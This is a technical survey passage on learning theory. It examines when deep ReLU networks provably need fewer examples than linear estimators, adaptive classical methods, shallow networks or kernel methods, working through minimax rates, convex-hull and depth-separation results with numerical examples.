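Proving that one learning method generalises better than another requires an upper bound on the better method's excess risk and a lower bound on the other's. Both bounds must hold for the same class of functions, because a method that converges slowly on the hardest smooth function may converge quickly on trees. For the tree with 64 inputs, theorists have an upper bound for deep networks but no lower bound for shallow ones. The strength of the claim also depends on which method the deep network is compared with.

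### From one named method to every estimator

The easiest competitor to beat is a single named method, such as a Fourier series with a fixed number of terms. The best linear estimator is harder to beat because its designer knows the class of functions and can choose any weights that do not depend on the outputs.

Adaptive classical methods go further by using the outputs to choose where to fit the function in more detail. Examples are wavelet thresholding and free-knot splines, which choose their breakpoints from the data. Regression trees split the input space with yes/no questions about one input at a time and predict the average output in each part. Projection pursuit searches for informative directions and fits a curve along each. Additive models are adaptive if they use the data to choose how much to smooth the curve for each input, and linear estimators if the smoothing is fixed in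 advance.

No estimator can beat the minimax rate, so a deep network that reaches it does at least as well as every competitor. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the term only when the upper and lower bounds match for the same class, measure of error and observation model, including the distribution of the inputs and the noise.

Most published lower bounds apply either to linear estimators or to all estimators, because both classes have exact definitions. Adaptive classical methods have no exact definition as a class, so theorists have to analyse them one at a time.

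Whether a deep network has an advantage can depend on the competitor. In Schmidt-Hieber's comparison, deep networks beat wavelets on functions of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d) with β ≤ 1. But a histogram that divides the range of the sum into N intervals and predicts the average output in each has squared bias of order N^(−2β) and variance of order N/n. Choosing N to balance the two gives an excess risk of order n^(−2β/(2β+1)), the same power of n as the deep network. The histogram is a linear estimator, so the gap disappears when the competitor is the best linear estimator for the class.

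### Why mixtures are hard for linear estimators

Linear estimators do have a general weakness, which Hayakawa and Suzuki prove in a few lines. Take a linear estimator with weights φᵢ(x), and write ξᵢ for the noise in the i-th output. Its error at x is

f̂(x) − f(x) = [ξ₁φ₁(x) + … + ξₙφₙ(x)] + [f(X₁)φ₁(x) + … + f(Xₙ)φₙ(x) − f(x)].

The first bracket does not involve f, and the second is linear in f. Now suppose that f is a mixture, f = tg + (1 − t)h, with t between 0 and 1. For the same inputs and noise, the error on f is t times the error on g plus (1 − t) times the error on h. The square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares. Averaging over inputs and noise therefore gives

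risk(f) ≤ t·risk(g) + (1 − t)·risk(h),

which is at most the larger of the two risks. A mixture can never be harder for a linear estimator than its hardest ingredient.

By the inequality, a linear estimator has the same worst excess risk over a class as over its convex hull, the set of all mixtures of the class's members. The result extends to limits of mixtures, and to estimators that add a fixed function to a linear one. The argument does not apply to a nonlinear estimator because its weights change with the outputs, so its error on a mixture is not the mixture of its errors.

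The theorem suggests that an adaptive learner has an advantage over a linear estimator when a small class has a large convex hull. The linear estimator's worst-case error then depends on the whole hull, while the adaptive learner's may depend only on the class.

### Jumps

Functions of one input that are constant except for a single jump form such a class. An average of many steps at different positions is a staircase, and staircases can approximate any function whose total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls, stays below a fixed bound. No linear estimator has a better rate than n^(−1/2) on functions of bounded total variation. Hayakawa and Suzuki conclude from the convex-hull theorem that the same limit holds for single steps.

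For example, suppose the jump has height 1, the noise has standard deviation 1 and n = 10,000. A moving average over a window of width w blurs the jump, which adds a squared bias of w/12, and has a variance of 1/(nw). The best window is about 0.035 wide and gives an excess risk of about 0.006. Quadrupling the data only halves this risk. A learner that tries every position for the jump and picks the best fit estimates only two levels and one position, so its excess risk is a few times 1/n, or less than 0.001.

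Hayakawa and Suzuki prove that, with n samples, the empirical risk minimiser over a suitable class of deep ReLU networks has excess risk of order (log n)³/n on functions with a fixed number of jumps. No estimator can do better than a constant times 1/n, and linear estimators reach only order 1/√n.

Hayakawa and Suzuki describe linear estimators as representative of shallow methods, but fitting a step does not require depth. Two ReLU units in one hidden layer produce a ramp of width 1/n, which differs from a unit step by less than 1/n in mean square. Hayakawa and Suzuki's bound on covering numbers then gives a shallow network with weights of order n an excess risk of order (log n)/n, smaller than their bound for the deep network. A regression tree with one split, which amounts to the search over jump positions described above, does equally well. The comparison therefore separates adaptive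 learners from non-adaptive ones.

Hayakawa and Suzuki extend the result to functions whose wavelet coefficients are sparse, meaning the i-th largest is at most a constant times i^(−1/p) for some p < 1. Deep networks reach an error of n^(−(1−p/2)) up to a factor of log³ n, which is n^(−3/4) for p = ½. If the class also includes functions with jumps, no linear estimator's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/2).

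The lower bound for linear estimators also depends on how fast the coefficients of fine waves decay. If they decay slowly enough, the rate in the bound becomes arbitrarily slow. Hayakawa and Suzuki take this as evidence that the gap between deep networks and linear estimators could be arbitrarily large. However, their upper bound for deep networks does not cover the slowest cases, so an arbitrarily large gap has not yet been proved.

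Thresholding also exploits this kind of sparsity if the statistician knows the wavelet. About n^(p/2) coefficients are larger than 1/√n. Keeping them adds 1/n each to the error, or n^(−(1−p/2)) in total, and dropping the others adds about the same. The total error therefore has the same power of n as the deep network's. Hayakawa and Suzuki's largest class also lets the waves shift and stretch by unknown amounts, which this calculation does not cover.

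### Functions that are smooth in some places and rough in others

The usual definition of β-smoothness limits how rough a function can be at every point. Besov spaces, a family of function classes from approximation theory, instead limit an average of the roughness over the input space, with a parameter p that sets the kind of average. A large p gives the roughest places much more weight, so the function must be about equally smooth everywhere. With p = 1, a function may have a few spikes or jumps if it is smooth elsewhere.

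Suzuki (2018), in *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning in Besov*, proves that the empirical risk minimiser over deep ReLU networks reaches the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)) on these Besov spaces, up to logarithms, if β > d(1/p − ½). This is the minimax rate, and its exponent does not depend on p, so an adaptive learner keeps the same exponent even when the roughness is concentrated in a few places.

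Linear estimators do pay for it. David Donoho and Iain Johnstone showed in 1998 that, for one input and p between 1 and 2, the rate of the best linear estimator is

n^(−2γ/(2γ+1)), with γ = β − (1/p − ½).

A linear estimator thus treats an unevenly β-smooth function as if it were only γ-smooth. The convex-hull theorem does not explain this loss, because these classes are already convex for p ≥ 1. Donoho and Johnstone used a larger set, the quadratic hull, which applies when the inputs lie on a fixed grid and the class is suitably symmetric in its wavelet coefficients.

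The table, for one input, leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Smoothness | Deep networks | Best linear estimator | Examples for an excess risk of 0.01, deep | Examples for an excess risk of 0.01, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, p = 2 | n^(−0.67) | n^(−0.67) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| β = 1, p = 1 | n^(−0.67) | n^(−0.50) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| β = 2, p = 1 | n^(−0.80) | n^(−0.75) | 316 | 464 |
| β = 3, p = 1 | n^(−0.86) | n^(−0.83) | 215 | 251 |

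The gap is large for rough functions and nearly vanishes for smooth ones.

Donoho and Johnstone's paper also contains a competitor that closes the gap, wavelet thresholding. *Frame-constrained Total Variation Regularization for White Noise Regression* (2018) credits them with proving that, for one input, thresholding reaches the minimax rate for functions of bounded variation. With more inputs, it reports known optimality proofs for thresholding only when β is greater than d(1/p − ½), which is also Suzuki's condition for deep networks. Thresholding therefore matches the deep network's power of n wherever Suzuki's theorem applies. *Empirical Bayes selection of wavelet thresholds* gives a rule that picks the thresholds from the data, so the user does not need to know β or p, and that achieves the best rate over a wide range of Besov spaces, including those with very small p. The assumptions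 differ slightly, since many of these proofs use a simplified model with noisy wavelet coefficients or inputs on a grid, whereas the network theorems assume random inputs.

Functions of bounded variation in two or more dimensions fall outside that range, so a deep network has to beat other classical methods there. *Total Variation Classes Beyond 1d* (2016) shows that on grids of any dimension every linear estimator is suboptimal for such functions. Total variation denoising, which penalises the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring predictions, is rate-optimal. Simple linear smoothers are optimal on smaller classes of evenly smooth functions.

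*Why minimax is not that pessimistic* (2009) finds that, for both linear and thresholding estimators, the rates for almost every function in a Besov space, in a suitable technical sense, agree with the worst-case rates. So the linear estimators' loss does not come from a few exceptional functions in the class.

*Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks* (Daubechies, DeVore and colleagues, 2019) makes the tie between networks and adaptive methods less surprising. On an interval, a shallow ReLU network with W units can produce every piecewise linear function with W − 1 breakpoints and none with more than W, so it is essentially a free-knot linear spline. Deep networks of fixed width can produce all the same functions with a comparable number of parameters. Daubechies and colleagues argue that networks should be compared with nonlinear methods such as free-knot splines, and that fixed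 bases are too weak a comparison. Their results concern approximation only and involve no data. They also note that existing lower bounds for Besov and similar classes hold for every method of approximation, so networks can bring only slight improvements there.

In some cases, a deep network's only advantage over linear estimators is a logarithmic factor. *Estimation error analysis of deep learning on the regression problem* (Tsuji and Suzuki, 2020) lets the smoothness vary with the input. The smoothness is lowest, at β, at a single point and rises with some power of the distance from it. When p = 2, the errors of the linear estimators and the deep network both scale as n^(−2β/(2β+d)) up to logarithmic factors, and the network gains only a power of log n. With β = 1, d = 10 and smoothness that rises in proportion to the distance, the gain at a million examples is about a factor of four if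 all constants are set to 1. The actual constants are unknown and could easily cancel or enlarge this gain.

### Smooth pieces with sharp boundaries

A photograph is smooth within each object and jumps at the outlines. Imaizumi and Fukumizu (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively*, model this with functions that are β-smooth inside each of a fixed number of pieces and may jump where the pieces meet. The boundaries themselves are α-smooth surfaces. The empirical risk minimiser over a class of deep ReLU networks has excess risk at most of order

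the larger of n^(−2β/(2β+d)) and n^(−α/(α+d−1)),

times log² n, and no estimator has a better power of n. The required number of layers depends on α, β and d but does not grow with n.

The term with β is the usual error from learning a smooth function. The term with α is the error from locating the boundary, which is a function of d − 1 variables. A learner that divides the boundary into patches of width w can place it to within about w^α, using about w^(−(d−1)) parameters. A fraction w^α of the inputs then falls on the wrong side, where the error does not shrink as w does, so the squared approximation error is about w^α. Estimating the parameters adds an error of about w^(−(d−1))/n. These two errors are equal at w = n^(−1/(α+d−1)), which gives the rate.

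Depth suits these functions because a jump along a curved surface is a composition of two simple functions. The network first computes a smooth function that is positive on one side of the surface and negative on the other, then applies a step function to it. Imaizumi and Fukumizu (2020), in *Advantage of Deep Neural Networks for Estimating Functions with Singularity on Hypersurfaces*, extend the upper bound to smooth activation functions, which can approximate a step function closely enough.

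The 2020 paper also shows that the excess risk of every linear estimator is at least of order n^(−α/(2α+d−1)). With two input variables and α = β = 2, the deep network reaches n^(−2/3), while linear estimators can do no better than n^(−2/5). Reaching an excess risk of 0.01 then takes 1,000 examples for the network and at least 100,000 for a linear estimator, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

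Comparing the exponents, Imaizumi and Fukumizu find that the deep network wins if d ≤ 2β, or if

α < 2β(d − 1)/(d − 2β).

With five inputs and β = 1, this requires α below about 2.7, which means fairly rough boundaries. Imaizumi and Fukumizu describe the remaining cases as ties.

A lower bound cannot show that linear estimators match deep networks, however, and a rough count suggests that they do worse in most of these cases too. Consider functions equal to 1 on a thin strip of width h and 0 elsewhere. The boundaries are flat, so they satisfy any smoothness condition. There are about h^(−d) clearly different strips, counting directions and positions, and each has a mean square of h. As with the zigzags in the variation space, a linear estimator either estimates all the coefficients, with an error of h^(−d)/n, or misses the strip, with an error of h. The two errors are equal at n^(−1/(d+1)),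 which is a slower rate than n^(−2β/(2β+d)) whenever β is greater than ½. For five inputs and β = 1, the count gives n^(−1/6) for linear estimators, compared with n^(−2/7) for the deep network when α is 2.7 or more. Deep networks therefore probably beat linear estimators in more cases than the published condition covers.

The advantage of deep networks over adaptive methods is less clear. Imaizumi and Fukumizu (2018) say their claim that other methods fail covers only linear ones. They note that curvelets and shearlets, wave-like functions stretched along edges, have optimality results for boundaries with two derivatives (α = 2). In their 2020 paper, they add that wavelet and curvelet estimators fall short of the optimal rate on the broader class studied there. They also note that the term n^(−α/(α+d−1)) is the classical rate for estimating a set with a smooth boundary. Neither paper gives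 a lower bound for regression trees or shallow networks.

The 2018 paper includes a small simulation with two inputs, one straight boundary and noise of standard deviation 0.5. The network had three hidden layers of three units each and was trained from 100 random starting points. It was compared with two kernel methods and a trigonometric series, whose settings were chosen by cross-validation. The network had the lowest error at every sample size from 100 to 1,500. This agrees with the theory, but all the competitors were linear in the training outputs once their settings were fixed, and a straight boundary is the easiest kind for a small ReLU network.

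### Smoothness that depends on direction

A function may vary quickly in one direction and slowly in the others. Suzuki and Nitanda (2019), in *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness*, give each input coordinate its own smoothness β₁, …, β_d and combine them into

β̃ = 1/(1/β₁ + … + 1/β_d).

Deep networks reach the minimax rate, n^(−2β̃/(2β̃+1)), up to a factor of log³ n. If all the smoothnesses equal β, then β̃ = β/d and this is the usual rate. With ten inputs, one of smoothness 1 and nine of smoothness 100, β̃ is 0.92 and the rate is n^(−0.65). If all ten have smoothness 1, the rate is n^(−0.17).

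Very little of this gain belongs to deep networks alone. Suzuki and Nitanda's lower bound for linear estimators has the exponent

(2β̃ − v)/(2β̃ + 1 − v), where v = 2/p − 1 for p < 2 and v = 0 otherwise.

When p is at least 2, the lower bound on the error of linear estimators has the same exponent as the deep network's error, so there is no proven gap. Earlier work has studied Gaussian processes and kernel ridge regression on such functions. A kernel can measure distance on a different scale for each input, if the user knows which inputs matter. When p is less than 2, linear estimators do worse for the same reason as on other unevenly smooth functions. With ten inputs, p = 1 and smoothness 11 in every direction, their error cannot fall faster than n^(−0.55), while the deep network's falls as n^(−0.69).

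A different gap appears when the learner does not know the directions. Suzuki and Nitanda consider functions g(w·x), where w is unknown, g has smoothness β > 1 and p = 1. The deep network's rate is n^(−2β/(2β+1)), and no linear estimator can converge faster than n^(−(2β+d)/(2β+2d)). For β = 2 and d = 10 inputs, these rates are n^(−0.80) and n^(−0.58). Their proof combines the convex-hull theorem with a representation of functions as mixtures of single-direction functions.

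The true gap for β = 2 is much larger. In its loosest form, the class contains single ReLU units in every direction. Mixtures of these units form the variation space, on which Parhi and Nowak showed that no linear estimator converges faster than n^(−3/(d+3)). By the convex-hull theorem, the same limit applies to the single units. For ten inputs, it is n^(−0.23).

Adaptive classical methods can also match the network here. Projection pursuit with a single direction fits a function g(w·x) by searching over w and over piecewise linear g with N freely placed breakpoints. For β = 2, the squared approximation error is of order N^(−4), and the method estimates about 2N + d parameters. The standard bound then gives an error of order n^(−4/5), up to logarithms and a factor that depends on d. The bound assumes an exact search for the best w, which may be hard to carry out, but the theorem for deep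 networks also assumes an exact minimiser.

### Functions that vanish on most of the input space

Lin's first theorem, on merely smooth functions, gives only a tie. Lin presents the second theorem as evidence that deep networks break through a limit on shallow ones. It concerns β-smooth functions with β ≤ 1 that are zero outside s cells of a grid with N cells per axis. The network has two hidden layers, as before. If n is at least 4^(2β+d) N^(2β+2d)/s, then with high probability its excess risk is at most of order

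n^(−2β/(2β+d)) (s/N^d)^(d/(2β+d)),

up to a logarithm. The factor with s/N^d, the fraction of cells where the function is active, makes this smaller than n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The comparison uses two different function classes. The limit that Lin cites, n^(−2β/(2β+d)), is the minimax lower bound over all β-smooth functions. It applies to deep networks too, and the hardest functions in that class are active in every cell. Lin gives no lower bound for shallow networks or any other competitor on functions that vanish on most cells.

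A histogram with k intervals per axis, where k is a multiple of N, provides a simple test. Where f is zero, its averages have no bias. Where it is not, f varies within a small cell by about k^(−β), so the total squared bias is of order k^(−2β) s/N^d. The variance is of order k^d/n. The two are equal at k = (ns/N^d)^(1/(2β+d)), and the excess risk is then

k^d/n = n^(−2β/(2β+d)) (s/N^d)^(d/(2β+d)).

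This is the rate in Lin's theorem without the logarithm. The histogram is a linear estimator, which puts it near the bottom of the ranking, so the theorem does not show an advantage of depth.

Neither learner makes full use of the zeros, because both estimate a value in every small cell, including the cells where f is zero. A learner that also selects which s large cells are active only has to estimate values in the small cells inside them. The standard bound on its excess risk, including the error from selection, is of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)) s/N^d, up to a logarithm. Suppose that f is active in 4 of 16 large cells, with two inputs, β = 1 and a million examples. The rate for all smooth functions is then 0.001, compared with 0.0005 for Lin's network and the histogram and 0.00025 for the learner that selects cells.

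If s and N are fixed, the zeros change only the constant. To change the power of n, Lin considers a single active cell that shrinks as the sample grows, with N = n^(1/(2β+2d)). This N just meets the theorem's condition if the constant 4^(2β+d) is ignored. For two inputs and β = 1, Lin gives the rate as n^(−5/6), but the theorem's formula gives n^(−2/3). Lin's exponent follows if the factor s/N^d is not raised to the power d/(2β+d), and that form would be correct for the learner that selects cells.

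### What logarithms do to a comparison

Comparing only the exponents leaves out the powers of log n in most upper bounds for deep networks, which can matter more than the exponents at realistic sample sizes. For h(x₁ + … + x₁₀) with β = 1, Schmidt-Hieber's upper bound for the deep network is n^(−2/3) log³ n, and the lower bound for wavelets is n^(−1/6). With all constants set to 1, the network's bound is 3.3 and the wavelets' is 0.32 at n = 1,000, and the network's bound is smaller only beyond about 24 million examples. The table repeats the calculation for three other comparisons.

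| Regression function | Upper bound, deep network | Lower bound, competitor | Network's bound is smaller beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| h(x₁ + … + x₁₀), β = 1 | n^(−2/3) log³ n | n^(−1/6), wavelets | 2.4 × 10^7 examples |
| One jump, one input | n^(−1) log³ n | n^(−1/2), linear | 2.4 × 10^7 examples |
| Smooth pieces, two inputs, α = β = 2 | n^(−2/3) log² n | n^(−2/5), linear | 2 × 10^10 examples |
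| Unevenly smooth, one input, β = 1, p = 1 | n^(−2/3) log³ n | n^(−1/2), linear | 10^34 examples |

These thresholds show what the theorems can support at a given sample size. They do not predict when a real network would overtake a real competitor, because the true constants are unknown and the logarithms may come from the proofs. With sharper proofs, the network's bound can be the smaller one at lower sample sizes. The bound of order (log n)/n for a shallow network on a single jump is smaller than n^(−1/2) at every sample size. For h(x₁ + … + x₁₀), the 2026 result on smooth compositional functions reduces log³ n to (log n)^(2/3), which lowers the network's bound at 1,000 examples to 0.036, compared with 0.32 for the wavelets.

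In other cases the power of the logarithm grows with the number of inputs. Suzuki studies functions with mixed smoothness, whose derivatives stay bounded even after differentiating β times in every input at once. This class includes additive functions and sums of products of one-variable functions. Suzuki notes that suitable classical estimators already avoid the curse of dimensionality for these functions. With d inputs and n examples, deep networks reach a rate of n^(−2β/(2β+1)) times log n to the power 2(d − 1)(β + u)/(2β + 1), where u depends on the class and is at least 0. With ten inputs, β = 1 and u = 0, the bound is n^(−2/3) log⁶ n. It is about 700 at a million examples and falls below 1 only at about 25 trillion.

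## Whether needing fewer neurons means needing fewer examples

The case for depth on functions like the tree with 64 inputs still lacks a lower bound on the number of examples a shallow network needs. The best-known theorems in favour of depth give lower bounds on the number of units (neurons) instead. They show that a small deep network can produce some functions that a shallow network needs an enormous number of units to imitate. Whether the shallow network also needs more examples is a separate question, which theorists have answered for only a few functions.

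### Separations in network size

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, uses a function of one variable. The tent function

τ(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½)

rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. As in Schmidt-Hieber's multiplication network, each further composition doubles the number of tents, so ten layers of two units each draw a sawtooth with 512 teeth.

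A shallow network with 100 units has at most 101 straight pieces, so it crosses the height ½ at most 101 times, while the sawtooth crosses it 1,024 times. Between its crossings, the network stays on one side of ½ while the sawtooth keeps switching sides. By Telgarsky's counting argument, the network is on the opposite side from the sawtooth throughout at least 40% of the 1,025 stretches between the sawtooth's crossings, compared with 50% for random guessing.

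Telgarsky's main theorem is that, for every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate to within an average distance of 1/64. For k = 20, the deep network has about 24,000 units in 16,000 layers, and no network with up to 20 layers and up to about a million units can approximate it that closely. In a version in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the deep network needs only about k² layers.

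*The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) shows that a network with two hidden layers and a width of order d^(19/4) can express a certain function of d inputs. A network with one hidden layer has a squared error above a fixed constant on this function unless its width grows exponentially with d, for nearly all activation functions and however large the weights are. Two layers are enough because the function depends (approximately) only on the length of the input vector, so the first layer can add up the squares of the coordinates and the second can apply a function of one variable to the sum.

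Eldan and Shamir's proof decomposes functions into waves. A single unit varies in only one direction, so it contains only waves that travel in that direction. In the space of all waves, a shallow network occupies one line per unit. Eldan and Shamir choose the distribution of the inputs so that each line thickens into a tube of fixed radius. The target contains fast waves in all directions equally, and each tube covers only about e^(−d) of these directions, where d is the number of inputs. With 50 inputs, that fraction is about 2 × 10^(−22), so a shallow network needs an enormous number of units to cover them.

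Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) show in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* that a shallow network with a smooth activation function needs about ε^(−d/β) units to approximate every β-smooth function of d inputs to within ε. A deep network needs only about (d − 1)ε^(−2/β) units if the function is a binary tree of β-smooth functions of two variables and the network has the same tree structure. With 64 inputs, β = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 10^32 and 630 units, ignoring constants.

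This comparison, like Lin's for functions that vanish on most of the input space, uses two different function classes. The number 10^32 applies to the hardest smooth function of 64 inputs, which need not have a tree structure. Poggio and colleagues argue that a shallow network cannot exploit the tree structure, but their theorem does not prove it. They do prove a lower bound on the error of shallow networks for another class of composite functions. With N units, however, that bound falls like 2^(−N/(d−1)), much faster than their upper bound for deep networks, N^(−4/d), so the two bounds do not establish a gap. There is still no lower bound for shallow networks on tree-structured functions, even for the number of units.

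The functions in the proven separations also oscillate very quickly. One standard example, from Amit Daniely, reduces to sin(2πd³‖x‖²), which goes through 1,000 cycles between the centre and the edge of the unit ball when the number of inputs, d, is 10. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) uses a simpler function, equal to 1 inside a ball and 0 outside, but its proof applies only to squared errors below about 1/d⁴.

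*Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Eldan and Shamir, 2019) shows that the gap disappears for functions of ‖x‖ with slopes of at most 1 when the required accuracy ε stays fixed as d grows, because a shallow network of polynomial width in d is then enough. The exponent of that polynomial is of order ε^(−9), or about a billion for ε = 0.1, so the result gives little practical reason to use shallow networks. The known exponential gaps therefore come from fast oscillation, or from an accuracy requirement that tightens as d grows, and not from the number of inputs alone.

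### Why the number of units is not enough

Showing that deep networks need fewer units than shallow ones is half of showing that they need fewer examples. A deep network with few units belongs to a small class, so the standard bound on estimation error guarantees that the empirical risk minimiser learns from a moderate number of examples. Telgarsky proves a version of this using the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks, the VC dimension is at most of the order of the number of parameters times the number of layers, up to a logarithmic factor.

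Showing that deep networks need fewer examples also requires a proof that shallow networks need many, and this does not follow from their needing many units. For example, a shallow ReLU network needs more than 350 units to stay within 0.000001 of the curve x(1 − x) between 0 and 1, whereas nine layers of the tent functions in Schmidt-Hieber's construction are enough. But the slope of the curve changes by only 2 in total, so its variation norm is small however many units the shallow network uses. Weight decay can then keep a network with a million units close to the curve, and the error bounds of Bach and of Parhi and Nowak do not get worse as the number of units grows.

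The slope of the 512-tooth sawtooth, by contrast, changes by about 2.1 million in total, so a shallow network needs large weights as well as many units to represent it. Learning therefore depends on whether a function forces a shallow network to have a large norm, and whether a large norm leads to a large error.

### A separation in examples

Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024), in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, answer both questions for one family of functions. They allow any number of units and control only the sum of the squares of all weights and biases. A function's representation cost at a given depth is the smallest such sum, divided by the number of layers, among all networks of that depth that produce the function. With one hidden layer, it is essentially the variation norm. The learner looks for a network with low error on the sample and low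 representation cost, as in training with weight decay.

The comparison favours the shallow learner. Among the many networks with a best possible trade-off between sample error and cost, it is given the one with the lowest error on new data, which no real learner could identify. The learner with two hidden layers must instead pick the lowest-cost network among those whose sample error is at most ε/4, where ε is its target error. The result also holds if it finds a network whose cost and sample error are within a constant factor of these values.

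The input consists of two vectors u and v of length one, each with d/2 coordinates and drawn uniformly at random. The output has no noise and equals

ψ(√(d/2) · (u·v)),

where ψ is a sawtooth with 3d/2 cycles between −1 and 1 that is zero elsewhere. With 100 inputs, there are 150 cycles, and a change of about 0.001 in u·v takes the output from a peak to a trough.

Parkinson and colleagues prove that, for large enough d, the shallow learner's expected squared error is at least 0.0001 unless it has at least 2^(Cd) examples, for some constant C > 0. The learner with two hidden layers has an error of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, once the number of examples exceeds a constant times

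d^15 log(1/δ)/ε².

The proof of the lower bound starts from Daniely's result that a shallow network needs exponentially many units to approximate functions of this kind. Any shallow network of cost R can be approximated to within a squared error of ε by a shallow network with about 3R²/ε units, by the same sampling argument that explains the rate for the variation space. A shallow network that approximates these functions must therefore have exponential cost, since otherwise sampling would produce a small network that also approximates them.

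The shallow learner has no reason to pay that cost, because a much cheaper network fits the data perfectly. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere lie far apart, so a shallow network can fit each example separately with a few units of modest weight. With probability at least ½, there is a network that fits all n examples at a cost of at most

32√2 · n^((d+6)/(d−2)).

For 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, this is about 80,000. A learner that looks for low cost never returns a network with a higher cost than this one, because this one already has no sample error. The cost of the learner's network therefore stays below the exponential threshold until n is exponential in d, and until then the network cannot be close to the target.

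A network with two hidden layers can approximate the target with complexity of order d^(5/2). The first layer approximates u·v by adding up products, each written as a difference of two squares, and the second layer computes the sawtooth. For networks of complexity M with two hidden layers, the error on new data exceeds the sample error by at most about M³/√n. Here M³ is about d^7.5, so the excess falls below ε when n is about d^15/ε².

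The reverse gap cannot occur with this input distribution. If the shallow learner succeeds with m examples, the argument about low-norm fits implies that some shallow network with a small weight norm approximates the target. Adding a layer that passes its input through unchanged gives a network with two hidden layers, whose norm is also small. The deeper learner therefore succeeds with a number of examples polynomial in m, d and 1/ε. This polynomial raises m to slightly more than the sixth power, so if the shallow learner needs 1,000 examples, the guarantee for the deeper one requires more than 10^18. The theorem therefore rules out only an exponential increase in the number of examples needed when the layer is added.

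The bounds for the main result are also loose. A squared error of 0.0001 corresponds to a typical error of 0.01 on outputs between −1 and 1, so the theorem does not show that the shallow learner fails badly. With all constants set to 1, the deeper learner's guarantee for an error of 0.0001 requires fewer than 2^d examples only when there are at least 133 inputs. Parkinson and colleagues expect that sharper proofs would raise the shallow learner's error and lower the deeper learner's sample complexity. The result still separates the two learners by the number of examples they need, with an upper bound and a lower bound for the same functions. It holds for networks of finite width if the shallow one has at least three units per example.

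The lower bound covers shallow networks chosen by minimising their weights, and other ways of choosing a shallow network might do better. The target also becomes steeper as d grows. Parkinson and colleagues know of no separation for functions whose slope stays bounded, and they cite Safran and colleagues as evidence that current techniques cannot prove one.

### The sawtooth and the tangent kernel

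Ganguli and Constantinescu keep the input dimension at one and let the depth of the target grow. They consider functions built by composing L shallow networks, each of width at most w, whose variation norms add up to at most R. If the variance of the noise is of order R², the minimax risk over this class lies between constant multiples of

Lw²R²/n and L²w²R²/n,

with an extra logarithm in the upper bound. The lower bound reflects the number of parameters, which is about Lw². The upper bound uses the VC dimension, which contains another factor of L. Ganguli and Constantinescu expect the lower bound to be the true rate.

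The sawtooth with L compositions belongs to this class with w = 2 and R = 6L. Ganguli and Constantinescu place it on a circle, where its main wave has frequency 2^(L−1). The tangent kernel's eigenvalue at frequency k is proportional to 1/k², so the squared kernel norm of the sawtooth is of order 4^L. From this they conclude that kernel regression needs about 4^L examples to reach a fixed error, whatever the kernel's depth, while the best estimator for the class needs at most about L⁴.

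For L = 10, these numbers are about 1.05 million and 10,000. Restoring the constants in the second bound raises it to L²w²R² = 100 × 4 × 3,600 = 1.44 million, which removes the advantage. The advantage returns at L = 11, where the numbers are 4.2 million and 2.1 million.

Two features of the calculation distort the comparison in opposite directions. The first makes the kernel look worse than it is. The 4^L figure comes from a lower bound for the hardest function with a given kernel norm, and the sawtooth may not be that function. A rough count for the sawtooth itself gives a smaller number of examples, proportional to 2^L. To reproduce a wave of frequency 512, kernel ridge regression must also leave the roughly 1,000 slower sines and cosines almost unpenalised, and each of these adds about σ²/n to the excess risk.

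The factor R² makes the network look worse. It comes from the class's assumption that the noise variance grows with R, although the sawtooth stays between 0 and 1. With noise of a fixed size, the standard bound for the empirical risk minimiser is about L²w²/n, or 4L²/n, up to logarithms. The table gives the number of examples at which each bound equals 1, ignoring logarithms and unspecified constants.

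| Compositions L | Kernel, published (4^L) | Kernel, rough count (2^L) | Network, published (144L⁴) | Network, fixed noise (4L²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 million | 1,024 | 1.44 million | 400 |
| 12 | 17 million | 4,096 | 3 million | 576 |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 1.05 million | 23 million | 1,600 |

The gap is exponential in either version, but at ten compositions it may be small.

The experiments test the argument about kernels on targets that networks can learn. On smooth waves, cos(kπx) with k from 1 to 5 and no noise, neither method had a growing advantage. With 50 examples of the slowest wave (k = 1), a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units had a test error of 2.5 × 10^(−6), and the kernel had 3.4 × 10^(−5). With 5,000 examples, the kernel had the lower error, about 10^(−11) against 10^(−7) for the network.

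The network learned sparse parities far better than the kernel did. The target was the product of 4 out of 30 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, so always predicting zero gives an error of 1. With 10,000 examples, the kernel's error was 1.01 and the network's was 3.2 × 10^(−7). The theory predicts that the kernel needs about 30⁴ = 810,000 examples. The network also needs more data when there are more inputs, and with 50 inputs and 5,000 examples its error was still 0.07.

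The network that outperformed the kernel had one hidden layer of 512 units, while the kernel was that of a network four layers deep. Parity does not require depth, since a shallow network with about d units can compute the parity of all d inputs, as Eldan and Shamir point out. The product of four ±1 inputs depends only on their sum. As the sum increases through −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the product alternates between 1 and −1, and a few ReLU units can compute this function. The parity experiment is therefore evidence for the benefit of learned features, but not evidence about whether a second hidden layer reduces the number of examples needed.

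### Sawtooths resist training

Ganguli and Constantinescu used parities because they could not train networks on the sawtooth. They varied depth, width, activation function and training algorithm, but with five or more compositions every network ended with a test error of about 1/12, the error from always predicting the average. Too little data did not cause the failure, since a small network can match the sawtooth exactly.

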